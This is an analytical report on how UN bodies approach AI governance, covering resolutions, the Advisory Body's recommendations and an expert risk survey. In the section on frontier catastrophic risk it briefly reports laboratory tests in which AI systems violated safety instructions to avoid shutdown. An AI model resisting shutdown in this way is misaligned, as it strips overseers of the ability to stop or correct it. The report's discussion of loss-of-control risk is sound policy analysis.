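# Present Harms, Development and Catastrophic Risk in United Nations AI Governance

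## How the United Nations came to deal with AI, and the priorities in dispute

The United Nations (UN), an organisation of 193 member states, has created three bodies to deal with artificial intelligence (AI) since October 2023. The High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 experts who advised the Secretary-General, the UN's chief official, for about a year. Several of its proposals went into the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that member states adopted in September 2024. In the Compact, governments promised to create the other two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who report each year on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other participants.

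These bodies can influence which problems governments look at, but none of them can regulate a company or block the release of a model. There are at least three views of which problems should come first.

### Three priorities

The present-harms framing gives priority to the harms AI already does to people, such as discrimination, surveillance, disinformation and abuse of children. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its *Preliminary Report* that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and sexual deepfakes (faked pictures or video of real people) now circulate more often online, and that women and children suffer disproportionately. The case for starting with present harms is that they already have victims, so legislatures can act on existing evidence rather than forecasts.

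In the development framing, the main concern is unequal access to AI's benefits and to the means of building it, especially for poorer countries. This gap is usually called the AI divide. The Panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. "AI will not close divides by itself," Amandeep Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in a United Nations press release. Gill argued that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data, while elsewhere AI can put people out of work and leave them dependent on systems that others designed.

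Frontier catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Panel gives the example of laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

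The argument for putting this risk first rests largely on timing, because the evidence comes from laboratory tests rather than an actual catastrophe. The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make big decisions, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. One could reply that this reasoning would justify spending on almost any imaginable danger. But part of the Panel's case is about current engineering, which it says lacks reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

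Many issues belong under more than one of these headings. Criminals already use AI to help with cyberattacks, which makes cybercrime a present harm, and the Panel also lists cyberattacks by novices with advanced AI among the possible routes to catastrophe. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical knowledge to assess the most capable models, so training people to do it would be both development aid and a safety measure.

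Time and money are harder to share. The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year, and governments gave it seven topics, from human rights to open-source software. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the Group of 77, a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies fight over mandates and lobby governments against one another as donor money shrinks. This rivalry is between agencies and not directly between priorities, but an agency that works on internet access and one that works on human rights will ask donors for different things.

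### What the UN can decide, and who speaks in it

Many of the founding texts are resolutions of the General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state sits. Each state has one vote and, unlike in the Security Council, none has a veto, as the Better World Campaign explains in *UN System, Explained* (2025). The Assembly can adopt a text by vote, or without one if no state insists on voting. Either way, according to Refworld's *UN General Assembly*, its decisions do not legally bind governments, although they carry the weight of world opinion.

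The Assembly has real power over the UN itself. It can create bodies, give the Secretary-General tasks and, under Article 17 of the United Nations Charter, approve the organisation's budget and divide the cost among the members. UN officials have to act when the Assembly "establishes" something or "requests the Secretary-General" to do something, but governments and companies are free to ignore it when it "encourages", "invites" or "calls upon" them to act. In 2024, for instance, the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but this did not ban those systems.

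Governments set the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or Resolution 79/325. The Assembly created both bodies but required the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources", and it only encouraged voluntary contributions beyond that.

The Panel's 40 members serve "in their personal capacity" and do not represent a government, an employer or any other organisation. The front matter of the *Preliminary Report* lists a country beside each name, but Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, is not Canada's delegate. Members are independent of governments, but the Assembly chose them, voting on the appointments in February 2026 for a term that runs to 11 February 2029, as Minkara (2026) reports. The Panel describes the report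 as a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it.

Experts who serve on the Panel in a personal capacity speak for themselves, but they still have interests. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology company. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two members from the same country or employer. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* thinks the Panel should have explained in the report how it manages such interests and the influence of its donors. This seems a fair complaint about transparency, though it is not evidence that anyone distorted a finding.

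In a negotiating forum, negotiators bargain over wording until enough governments accept it. A scientific panel assesses research and can publish conclusions that some governments dislike. Some bodies combine the two, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where experts write the reports but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI Panel has no such step, and its findings do not need UN approval.

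That freedom has a drawback. Oweke argues that too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. The AI Panel also has less time than the climate panel. It has to produce a report every year, while the climate panel takes six to seven years over a cycle of reports, with extensive review of the drafts.

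The Dialogue is on the political side of this line, but governments and other participants hold discussions rather than negotiate a treaty, and two co-chairs write a summary. Only the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are tasked with consulting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

### From the 2020 road map to two resolutions

The UN's work on AI grew out of its work on the internet. In 2018 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. He responded to its recommendations in the *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), much of which concerns people who are not online. In 2019 close to 87% of individuals in developed countries used the internet, compared with 19% in the least developed countries, and Guterres cited an estimate that universal, affordable access in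 Africa by 2030 might cost as much as $100 billion.

Only seven of the 96 paragraphs come under the heading of AI. In them Guterres warned about deepfakes that sway public opinion and facial recognition that erodes human rights. He also wrote that developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums on AI, and that no common platform brought together the more than 160 existing sets of AI principles. These paragraphs already contain both the present-harms and the development framing. Guterres came closest to discussing loss of control in a passage on weapons that might make life-and-death decisions without a human. The Assembly's later AI resolutions, of March 2024, July 2024 and August 2025, all exclude military AI.

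Guterres also announced an advisory body on AI that would include member states. It was not formed until October 2023, and by then the design had changed. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in their personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

Days later, in November 2023, the British government hosted the first in a series of government summits on AI, at Bletchley Park. The organisers invited a small group and began with the safety of frontier systems. In the General Assembly, by contrast, all 193 member states have a seat, and discussion had so far been about access and rights.

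In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence checked which states were party to seven international AI initiatives from 2019 to 2024, including the declarations from the Bletchley summit and its follow-up in Seoul. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none. These included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western European and Others Group (WEOG).

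The choice of initiatives skews the result somewhat. One of the seven is a G7 process, and those seven countries are the G7's members, so any other country was unlikely to have joined all seven initiatives. The count also leaves out regional agreements. But a different selection would probably still show low participation in Africa, where only six states had joined any of the seven.

There is a decent argument for limiting negotiations to a few governments. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, as the Panel notes, so a deal among a few governments could cover most frontier models. The argument for universal membership is that all other countries have to live with the results, and that a government with no part in making a rule has little reason to follow it.

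In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and the other by China. The US-led resolution, 78/265, was the Assembly's first on the subject. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), and the Assembly's records show that it passed without a vote on 21 March.

In the sponsors' draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the Assembly first resolves to bridge AI and other digital divides, although the title suggests a focus on safety. The second paragraph presents safe, secure and trustworthy AI as a means of reaching the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that UN members set in 2015, and the fifth addresses human rights. The draft also defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" broadly to include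 systems that are explainable, inclusive and "sustainable development oriented".

Their list of dangers begins with slower progress on development, followed by wider divides, bias, discrimination, unreliable information and loss of privacy. Accidents and malicious actors come last. The order alone proves little, but the long paragraph on safeguards and regulation has a similar emphasis. Only one of its 17 measures mentions "advanced" AI systems, and that measure concerns information sharing.

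China's resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July 2024 with over 140 sponsors and American support, as ABC News reported in *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. It is about building capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and build AI. In the resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), member states again put the AI divide first, this time together with cooperation to build capacity in developing countries. They called the eradication of poverty the greatest global challenge for sustainable development. They gave much less space to risk, which appears mostly in general phrases and in a passage on racism and algorithmic bias.

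The Assembly also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a phrase probably aimed at the United States. China's ambassador praised the American role in the resolution but attacked a proposed US rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

So the two rival powers backed texts with the same opening commitment. After that, the American resolution focused on detailed safeguards and human rights, and the Chinese one on practical help for poorer countries. Neither gave frontier catastrophic risk a prominent place. The only task the Assembly set the Secretary-General in resolution 78/311 was to report, again within existing resources, on the difficulties developing countries face.

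### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

- 11 June 2020: Guterres issues the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation and announces plans for an advisory body on AI.
- 26 October 2023: Guterres convenes the Advisory Body.
- November 2023: The British government hosts the Bletchley summit.
- 21 December 2023: The Advisory Body issues its interim report.
- 21 March 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265.
- 1 July 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311.
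- 19 September 2024: The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.
- 22 September 2024: Member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/325.
- 12 February 2026: The Panel's 40 members, whom the Assembly chose from more than 2,600 candidates, begin their term.
- 3 March 2026: The Panel meets for the first time.
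- 1 July 2026: The Panel publishes its *Preliminary Report*.
- 6–7 July 2026: The first Dialogue takes place in Geneva.
- 21 September 2026: The Panel releases its first thematic brief, on AI agents and the loss of human control.

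## The 2024 report Governing AI for Humanity

Guterres asked the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to set out options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could go into detail about a new international agency for AI. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the second report, came out almost three weeks late. It makes seven recommendations, none of which is to create such an agency.

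The members call the text a "majority consensus" and say that nobody had to endorse every point. It is therefore a reasonable guide to what most of them could accept, but not to what any one of them believed.

*Governing AI for Humanity* begins its argument with a "global governance deficit". Companies build AI from data, minerals and hardware from all over the world and sell it almost everywhere, but national laws stop at the border. A few companies in a few countries therefore make decisions that affect people who have no say in them. The report argues that neither markets nor any government acting alone could fix this, and divides the deficit into gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

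### Representation, coordination and implementation

*Governing AI for Humanity*'s evidence on representation was a count of the states that had joined seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven states had joined all of them and 118 had joined none, figures the UN (2024) put near the top of its press release. Of the other 68 states, 44 had joined only one or two. A state counted as a party only if its own government had endorsed the text, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

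A government can endorse a declaration that others wrote, so probably fewer governments had real influence over these initiatives than the count indicates.

It also gives little indication of which absences matter most. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration in November 2023 but not the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand did the reverse. The 118 missing states are the main problem in the development framing, but for frontier catastrophic risk, China's absence from the Seoul statement may matter more than all 118 together, because Chinese companies build some of the most capable models.

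The Advisory Body wanted all countries to take part in AI governance, for both fairness and effectiveness. It noted that the big initiatives rarely covered topics important to some regions, such as access to computing power or the use of AI in war. It also thought that a ban on a dangerous kind of AI would work only if governments everywhere accepted it. It conceded that small groups of countries are understandable early on, while governments are still experimenting.

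Coordination fails when separate initiatives produce incompatible rules, and the members found this problem within the UN as well. They counted 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, including the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the Biological Weapons Convention. The implications of these instruments for AI are still unsettled. Another 29 documents deal specifically with AI, but none is binding. The number of technical standards for AI also grew from three in 2018 to 117 by mid-2024, but the organisations that write them have not agreed on definitions of "fairness" or "safety".

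The implementation gap is the distance between commitments and results, and the members included two different problems in it. The first is weak accountability. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to comply with AI principles, and people harmed by an AI system often have no remedy. The second is a lack of money and skills. The members cited an estimate that giving poorer countries a basic level of AI capacity would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, which is less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. Even the low figure is about six times what donors gave in 2023 to the Joint SDG Fund, an existing UN fund for the Sustainable Development Goals. Companies had given that fund a total of $83,155 since 2017.

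### Asking who is at risk

*Governing AI for Humanity* calls it "a fool's errand" to draw up a complete list of AI risks for all time. It proposes a vulnerability-based approach, which sorts risks by who or what may be harmed instead of by the type of technology or hazard. The four headings are individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. This approach is meant to get policymakers to ask who is at risk, where, and who should answer for the harm.

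A 12-year-old might use a chatbot for homework, and later for company in the evenings. An assessor with a list of hazards might check whether the chatbot invents facts, gives dangerous instructions or leaks personal data. The chatbot could do well on all of these checks with a typical adult user and still be bad for the child.

An assessor who starts with the child asks different questions. Can a 12-year-old tell a chatbot's confident mistake from a fact? Did the company design the chatbot to keep users talking? What will happen over the next ten years to what the child has told it? Does the chatbot work as well in the child's own language as in English? Can the child stop using it if the school has made it part of lessons?

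These questions lead to different policies. In the Advisory Body's consultation on children, the proposals included mandatory child impact assessments, age-appropriate products, a ban on using children as subjects in AI experiments, and research into how AI affects their development over time. The members also wanted developers to leave out addictive personalised features. Responsibility extends beyond the developer, who mostly handles the hazard list, to the school that buys the chatbot and the ministry that approves it. If the user were a nurse in a rural clinic, the same chatbot would raise different questions, probably starting with wrong diagnoses.

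The main strength of the approach is that it reveals harms that an assessment based on the average user can hide. Its main weakness is that it
 offers no method for comparing the likelihood or severity of the dozens of possible harms under its four headings, which range from fake friends to nuclear systems. A minister with money for two programmes could use it to identify who might be harmed, but would need another way to decide whom to help first.

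The scheme spreads catastrophic risks across several categories. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems appear under risks to individuals, at the end of a list of health and safety issues that also includes loneliness and self-driving cars. Terrorism and the escalation of conflicts come under politics and society, and the stability of critical infrastructure comes under the economy. Loss of control has no entry. The members did list "loss of human autonomy", but next to manipulation and nudging, so they seem to have meant a person's freedom to choose.

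The method may partly explain this. If an AI system could kill people everywhere, everyone is at risk, so asking who is at risk does not help a policymaker much. The question is still useful for preparedness, since a pandemic from an engineered virus would probably do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. But to prevent one, governments need to ask about the technology itself, and find out which AI systems could help someone make the virus.

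### The seven recommendations

The members grouped their proposals under common understanding, common ground, common benefits and coherent effort. Grouped by the priorities in dispute, they look like this:

| No. | Recommendation | What it would do | Priority it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | Development |
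| 5 | Global fund for AI | Pool money and donated resources for countries that lack the means to build or adapt AI | Development |
| 6 | Global AI data framework | Set common principles for the origin, use and exchange of training data | Development, with some protection against present harms |
| 1 | International scientific panel | Report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | All three |
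| 2 | Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and share serious incidents voluntarily | All three, with an emphasis on human rights and development |
| 3 | AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and find the gaps | All three |
| 7 | AI office | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | None in particular |

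Three of the report's seven recommendations mainly serve development, and none is only about present harms or only about frontier catastrophic risk. This count is crude, because one good scientific panel could matter more than several funds. But the details also favor development. The Advisory Body wanted the panel to publish a quarterly digest on how AI could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, but to report on new risks only when the need arose.

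*Governing AI for Humanity* does include some less prominent proposals on AI safety. It suggests that the AI office should start the dialogue on "risk thresholds and safety frameworks", which is close to the topics of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In a footnote, it also suggests that participants could debate a ban on developing uncontrollable AI systems. Part of the global fund would pay for tools to test whether models are safe.

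### Catastrophe and the question of an agency

The members mentioned extinction in the summary and near the end of the main text. In their consultations they had met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and others who feared mass unemployment or even extinction. A footnote in the summary links to a 2023 Center for AI Safety statement in which AI researchers and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but the members did not quote or discuss it. They wrote that they did not know which future was more likely, and that they had focused on "near-term opportunities and risks, based on science and grounded in fact".

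*Governing AI for Humanity* gave two reasons for not recommending an agency: nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments had little desire for an expensive new organisation. Better research might one day make that case, but it would not by itself make governments willing to pay.

The Advisory Body did leave the door open. It named three developments that might justify a formal process towards an agency:

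- the prospect of someone developing AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, a company or a state;
- signs of "superintelligence", a word usually applied to AI far more capable than any human, which the members said did not exist in 2024.

The members even sketched what an agency might do, from setting safety standards and investigating incidents to verifying that states keep their obligations. Just before the thresholds, they warned that AI is so fast, autonomous and opaque that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, it may mean that "any response will come too late". Guterres said more bluntly in July 2026 that "the cost of waiting is rising", as the reporter Olivia Le Poidevin noted.

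The refusal, the thresholds and the warning are consistent up to a point. The members could reply that they were not proposing to wait. The panel and the dialogue would watch for danger, and governments could build something stronger once signs of it appeared. Two of the thresholds are compatible with this, since a "prospect" or a sign can come before any harm.

The threshold about untraceable systems is harder to defend, because it refers to systems that are already in use. All three thresholds are also vague. The members wrote that no one understands AI well enough "to fully control its outputs", so one government could argue that the world had passed the first threshold in 2024, while another could deny it for decades. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a threshold has been passed. The members suggested that the panel could commission research on the question for its quarterly digests,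 but they had reserved those digests for the Sustainable Development Goals.

The biggest problem is the time between a warning and a response. In the members' example, governments first agreed limits on chemical weapons in 1899 and reached the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. An AI treaty could be quicker, but even five years could be too long if the warning about speed is right. The members had a plausible plan for noticing danger but not much of one for acting on it quickly. Without needing a treaty, they could have asked the panel to define "uncontrollable" or UN lawyers to draft an agency's statute in advance.

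### What changed after the interim report

The Advisory Body had published its interim report in December 2023, about eight weeks after Guterres convened it. The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) opens with AI's promise, including the hope that it could help developing countries transform public health. Its central proposal is a list of seven functions for international governance, but the members left open which institutions should perform them (UN, 2023).

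They arranged the functions from "soft" to "hard". The softest was scanning for risks and building scientific consensus. Next came making countries' rules compatible, mediating between safety standards, helping people develop and test models across borders, and then sharing data, computing power and talent. Reporting and peer review were near the hard end, and the hardest was setting norms and holding states and companies to them.

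Most of the soft functions have a counterpart in the final report. The panel would build consensus, the dialogue and the standards exchange would work on compatibility, and the network and the fund would share resources. The two hardest functions have almost no counterpart, except that governments could voluntarily report serious incidents to the dialogue.

The Advisory Body attributed this to the feedback it received. Respondents said that enforcement would first need treaty obligations and that the case for it had not yet been made. Others asked for a body with "muscle and teeth", but the members went with the more cautious view.

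The final report kept parts of the interim report, including the vulnerability-based approach and five guiding principles, one of which bases AI governance on the UN Charter and human rights law. Respondents to the consultation complained that the interim report had too little about training data, and their feedback strongly influenced the data framework.

The consultation may also have shaped what the members left out of the report. They list 19 expert sessions from the spring of 2024, and none of the titles mentions advanced AI, loss of control or catastrophe. Two sessions were on agriculture, two on standards and three on peace and security. Severe risks could well have come up in the security sessions, or in the session on open-source AI and the direction of the technology.

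Some critics had found the interim report unclear. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* asked whether the UN should build new institutions, adapt existing rules or just be "a kind of global scold". Bryson (2024), in *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, thought it read as if it had "fragmented authorship". The members say the final report also has many authors, which might explain why its warning against waiting appears so close to its decision to wait.

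### Too little on catastrophe, or too little on rights?

Early news coverage mostly repeated the recommendations. Reuters' *UN advisory body makes seven recommendations for governing AI* began with the scientific panel. GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* disclosed that GZERO's founder, Ian Bremmer, had been a rapporteur of the Advisory Body. More substantial objections come from two opposite directions.

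The Advisory Body's members may have underweighted severe risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that AI's default course is highly likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction, through loss of control, misuse, war between great powers or permanent authoritarian regimes. If that is right, it is hard to justify spending diplomatic effort on a data framework. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, advocates the new international agency that the Advisory Body declined to recommend.

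The objection would apply even if the chance of such a catastrophe were only 1%. The members said they did not know which future was more likely, and people who cannot rule out a disaster on that scale have a reason to prepare for it. Their preference for risks "grounded in fact" also counts against any danger that has never happened before, since there are bound to be few facts about it.

The best reply is that states were not prepared to create an agency in 2024, and that it is unclear what its inspectors would have inspected. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors specific materials that are hard to obtain and mostly under state control. The members pointed out that AI is different. They also described the bargain behind the nuclear agency, in which states accept safeguards in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A poor country has little reason to accept limits on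 AI if it gets nothing in return. On this view, the network and the fund provide early benefits that could lead to a later safety agreement, and the members suggested that shared benefits could be part of such a bargain.

 

That reply justifies the decision against an agency but not the vague thresholds, since clear thresholds would have taken very little effort and needed no agreement between governments.

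The opposite objection is that the report is weak on rights and enforcement. Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that works on digital policy, had supported the members throughout the process and was disappointed with the result. GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) argues that the members abandoned the interim report's principle that "form follows function". It says they added mechanisms to fill gaps in the existing patchwork instead of working out what good governance requires and building towards it.

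GPD was particularly unhappy that the members now put less emphasis on aligning national rules with human rights standards. It wanted the UN to be able to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping more people gain access to AI. It also feared that a single AI office, probably in New York, would be less open to outside groups than the UN's many scattered forums.

The members did write that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance and that this applies to all seven recommendations. Human rights treaties already bind the states that have joined them, with or without a new AI body. On weapons, the members went beyond general principles by calling for clear red lines against AI that selects and attacks targets by itself, and by urging governments to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. GPD's preferred order would also make poorer countries wait for access while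 others negotiated the standards.

Still, this objection is hard to answer in full, because the members had made much the same complaint themselves. They criticised a system in which compliance is voluntary and remedies are rare, then proposed a dialogue with voluntary reporting, a register of standards and a fund that depends on donations.

A body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force would have been an option between this and a full agency. The Advisory Body praised the task force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It is not based on a treaty, but its members review one another's performance, and countries that fall short suffer damage to their reputation. A similar system for AI could have covered both human rights and the safety of frontier models. The interim list of functions included peer review, but no recommendation in the final report provides for it.

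## The Advisory Body's survey of 348 experts

The members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence chose to concentrate on near-term risks, and they had some data on how other experts saw those risks. In May 2024, at their request, the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, which housed their secretariat, surveyed 348 experts. The Advisory Body published the results of this "AI Risk Global Pulse Check" in an annex to its 2024 report. The United Nations calls the survey the "most comprehensive" exercise of its kind. Its most unusual feature is that half the respondents were not nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group (WEOG), so the results can be used to test some common beliefs about which regions worry about which risks.

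### Who answered, and what they rated

The envoy's office first invited its own contacts and those of the Advisory Body, including people who had taken part in the expert sessions. From 13 to 25 May it kept adding names through referrals from early respondents and regional networks, particularly from regions underrepresented in debates about AI. The 348 people who replied came from 68 countries and gave their personal views. WEOG nationals made up 175 of the respondents, and other nationals made up 173. Men outnumbered women by 191 to 155, and the ratio was almost the same in both groups, so differences in gender balance cannot explain the regional results. The United States had 72 respondents, compared with 67 from all of Africa and 14 from China.

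Respondents rated their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months, or by about November 2025. The scale ran from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned).

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Mean, WEOG | Mean, all others | Women's mean minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 | 0.41 |
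| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 | 0.15 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 | 0.33 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 | 0.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 | 0.60 |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 | 0.29 |
| Human rights violations | 61% | 3.70 | 3.86 | 0.63 |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% | 3.54 | 3.83 | 0.44 |
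| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% | 3.53 | 3.88 | 0.47 |
| Environmental harms | 55% | 3.51 | 3.57 | 0.54 |
| Violation of intellectual property | 54% | 3.49 | 3.62 | 0.29 |
| Harms to labour | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 | 0.16 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 | 0.25 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 | 0.29 |

The three harms at the top of the table are damage to information integrity (such as disinformation and impersonation), military use by states, and inequality. At least half of the respondents were worried about every item except the last two. One of those two is unintended autonomous actions, the closest item to loss of control, which was listed in the questionnaire as an example of it. Opinion on this item was widely spread, with 16% very concerned and 14% not concerned at all. By comparison, 51% were very concerned about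 information integrity.

### Is loss of control a rich country's worry?

WEOG respondents were less worried about unintended autonomous actions than respondents from other regions, with a mean of 2.95 against 3.28. Among those surveyed, then, concern about loss of control was not concentrated in the rich countries that led the early summits on frontier AI. The regional means were 3.33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 3.32 in Africa and 3.31 in Asia-Pacific. Eastern Europe was lower at 2.85, but only 13 respondents came from there.

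The gap on autonomous actions seems too large to be explained only by respondents outside WEOG using the top of the scale more freely. They gave higher ratings for 12 of the 14 harms, but their ratings were only 0.13 points higher on average, and the gap on autonomous actions was more than twice that. The Asia-Pacific group was less worried than WEOG about nine of the 14 harms, yet it rated autonomous actions 0.36 points higher.

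The gap of about 0.33 points could also be due to chance. The annex gives no margins of error, but the spread of answers implies a margin of a little under 0.3 points if one treats the respondents as a random sample, which they were not. The gap is therefore probably real but could be quite small.

Non-WEOG nationality is also an imperfect proxy for living in a poor country, because Japan and South Korea are outside WEOG and 38 of the 173 non-WEOG nationals lived in WEOG countries. But Africa's high mean makes it unlikely that rich Asian countries explain the whole result.

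The survey is decent evidence that experts outside rich countries also worry about loss of control, but not that they would deal with it first. Autonomous actions ranked 13th out of 14 among non-WEOG respondents and last among WEOG respondents. African respondents rated it 3.32, compared with 4.45 for the use of AI by states in armed conflict. An African government could cite these figures to ask for a seat in talks on frontier safety, but not to argue that those talks should come before everything else.

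### Women, men and people who build AI

Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms. The largest gaps were on human rights violations and discrimination, at about 0.6 points each, larger than any gap between WEOG respondents and the rest. On autonomous actions, women averaged 3.26 and men 3.01.

Technical expertise made much less difference to how worried respondents were about losing control of AI. The 127 who reported expertise in training or developing AI averaged 0.05 points below the overall mean on autonomous actions, and the other respondents, who included lawyers, officials and academics, averaged 0.03 points above it.

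This may be less reassuring than the experts' technical knowledge suggests, because someone can be very good at training AI models without having read much about how they might escape control. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts with strong machine learning skills had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The Pulse Check had no separate category for safety researchers, so nobody can tell whether they answered differently.

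### How the forecast held up

The 18 months ended in November 2025. Whether the answers were right is hard to judge because respondents stated levels of concern rather than probabilities, and the questionnaire did not define "substantially more serious".

The respondents' clearest prediction was that the adoption of AI would accelerate. Some 89% expected this, and none expected adoption to slow down. They seem to have been right, since the Panel found in July 2026 that adoption had accelerated broadly but unevenly, with the global South far behind (UN News, 2026). That unevenness also fits the respondents' concern about inequality.

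Some evidence also supports the experts' concern about criminals. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. But that total includes crimes committed without AI, and part of the rise came before the survey.

On loss of control, the worried and unworried respondents were each partly right. Among those very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. This minority picked the right technology, though perhaps slightly early. Companies did start selling agents widely in 2025, but the incident involving AI agents that the Panel later examined happened in 2026, after the 18 months were over.

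### From levels of concern to priorities

The Advisory Body called the results a "snapshot" and did not treat the table's order, with disinformation first and loss of control near the end, as an order of priority for action. It used the regional and gender differences mainly to argue that more kinds of people should help define AI risks. It also used the survey to support its vulnerability-based approach. When respondents named groups they particularly feared for, 46 of the 188 who gave a meaningful answer mentioned the global South and 43 mentioned marginalised communities.

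The results agree with the members' preference for near-term risks, and a government might well quote them in support of it, but the short horizon built that preference into the question. The members were designing institutions meant to last for decades. The Panel that grew out of their proposal published its first report seven months after the end of the period respondents were asked to consider.

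A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026 shows how much the time horizon matters. The institute asked AI experts for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years of starting. The median expert put this at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and at 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it is slow. An expert could therefore tell the UN that nothing terrible was likely by November 2025 while believing that the risk over the century was very high.

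The argument for a short horizon is that people know more about next year than about 2100. This is a good reason to trust the Pulse Check on disinformation, but its low ratings for loss of control do not show that the long-run risk is low.

A scale of concern also mixes up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The lowest of those forecasts was 0.08% by 2030. Ten percent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so the expected toll (deaths multiplied by probability) is roughly 650,000. An expert who believed this might still tick "slightly concerned", since the catastrophe almost certainly won't happen. The expected toll is a rough figure, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.08% risk from a 0.008% risk, which would make it ten times smaller. An average of ratings from 1 to 5 shows neither the size of the possible harm nor the uncertainty about its probability.

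Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to deal with it directly. They surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025, as the Pulse Check's 18 months were ending. The survey had three rounds, and participants could revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous ratings and reasons. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

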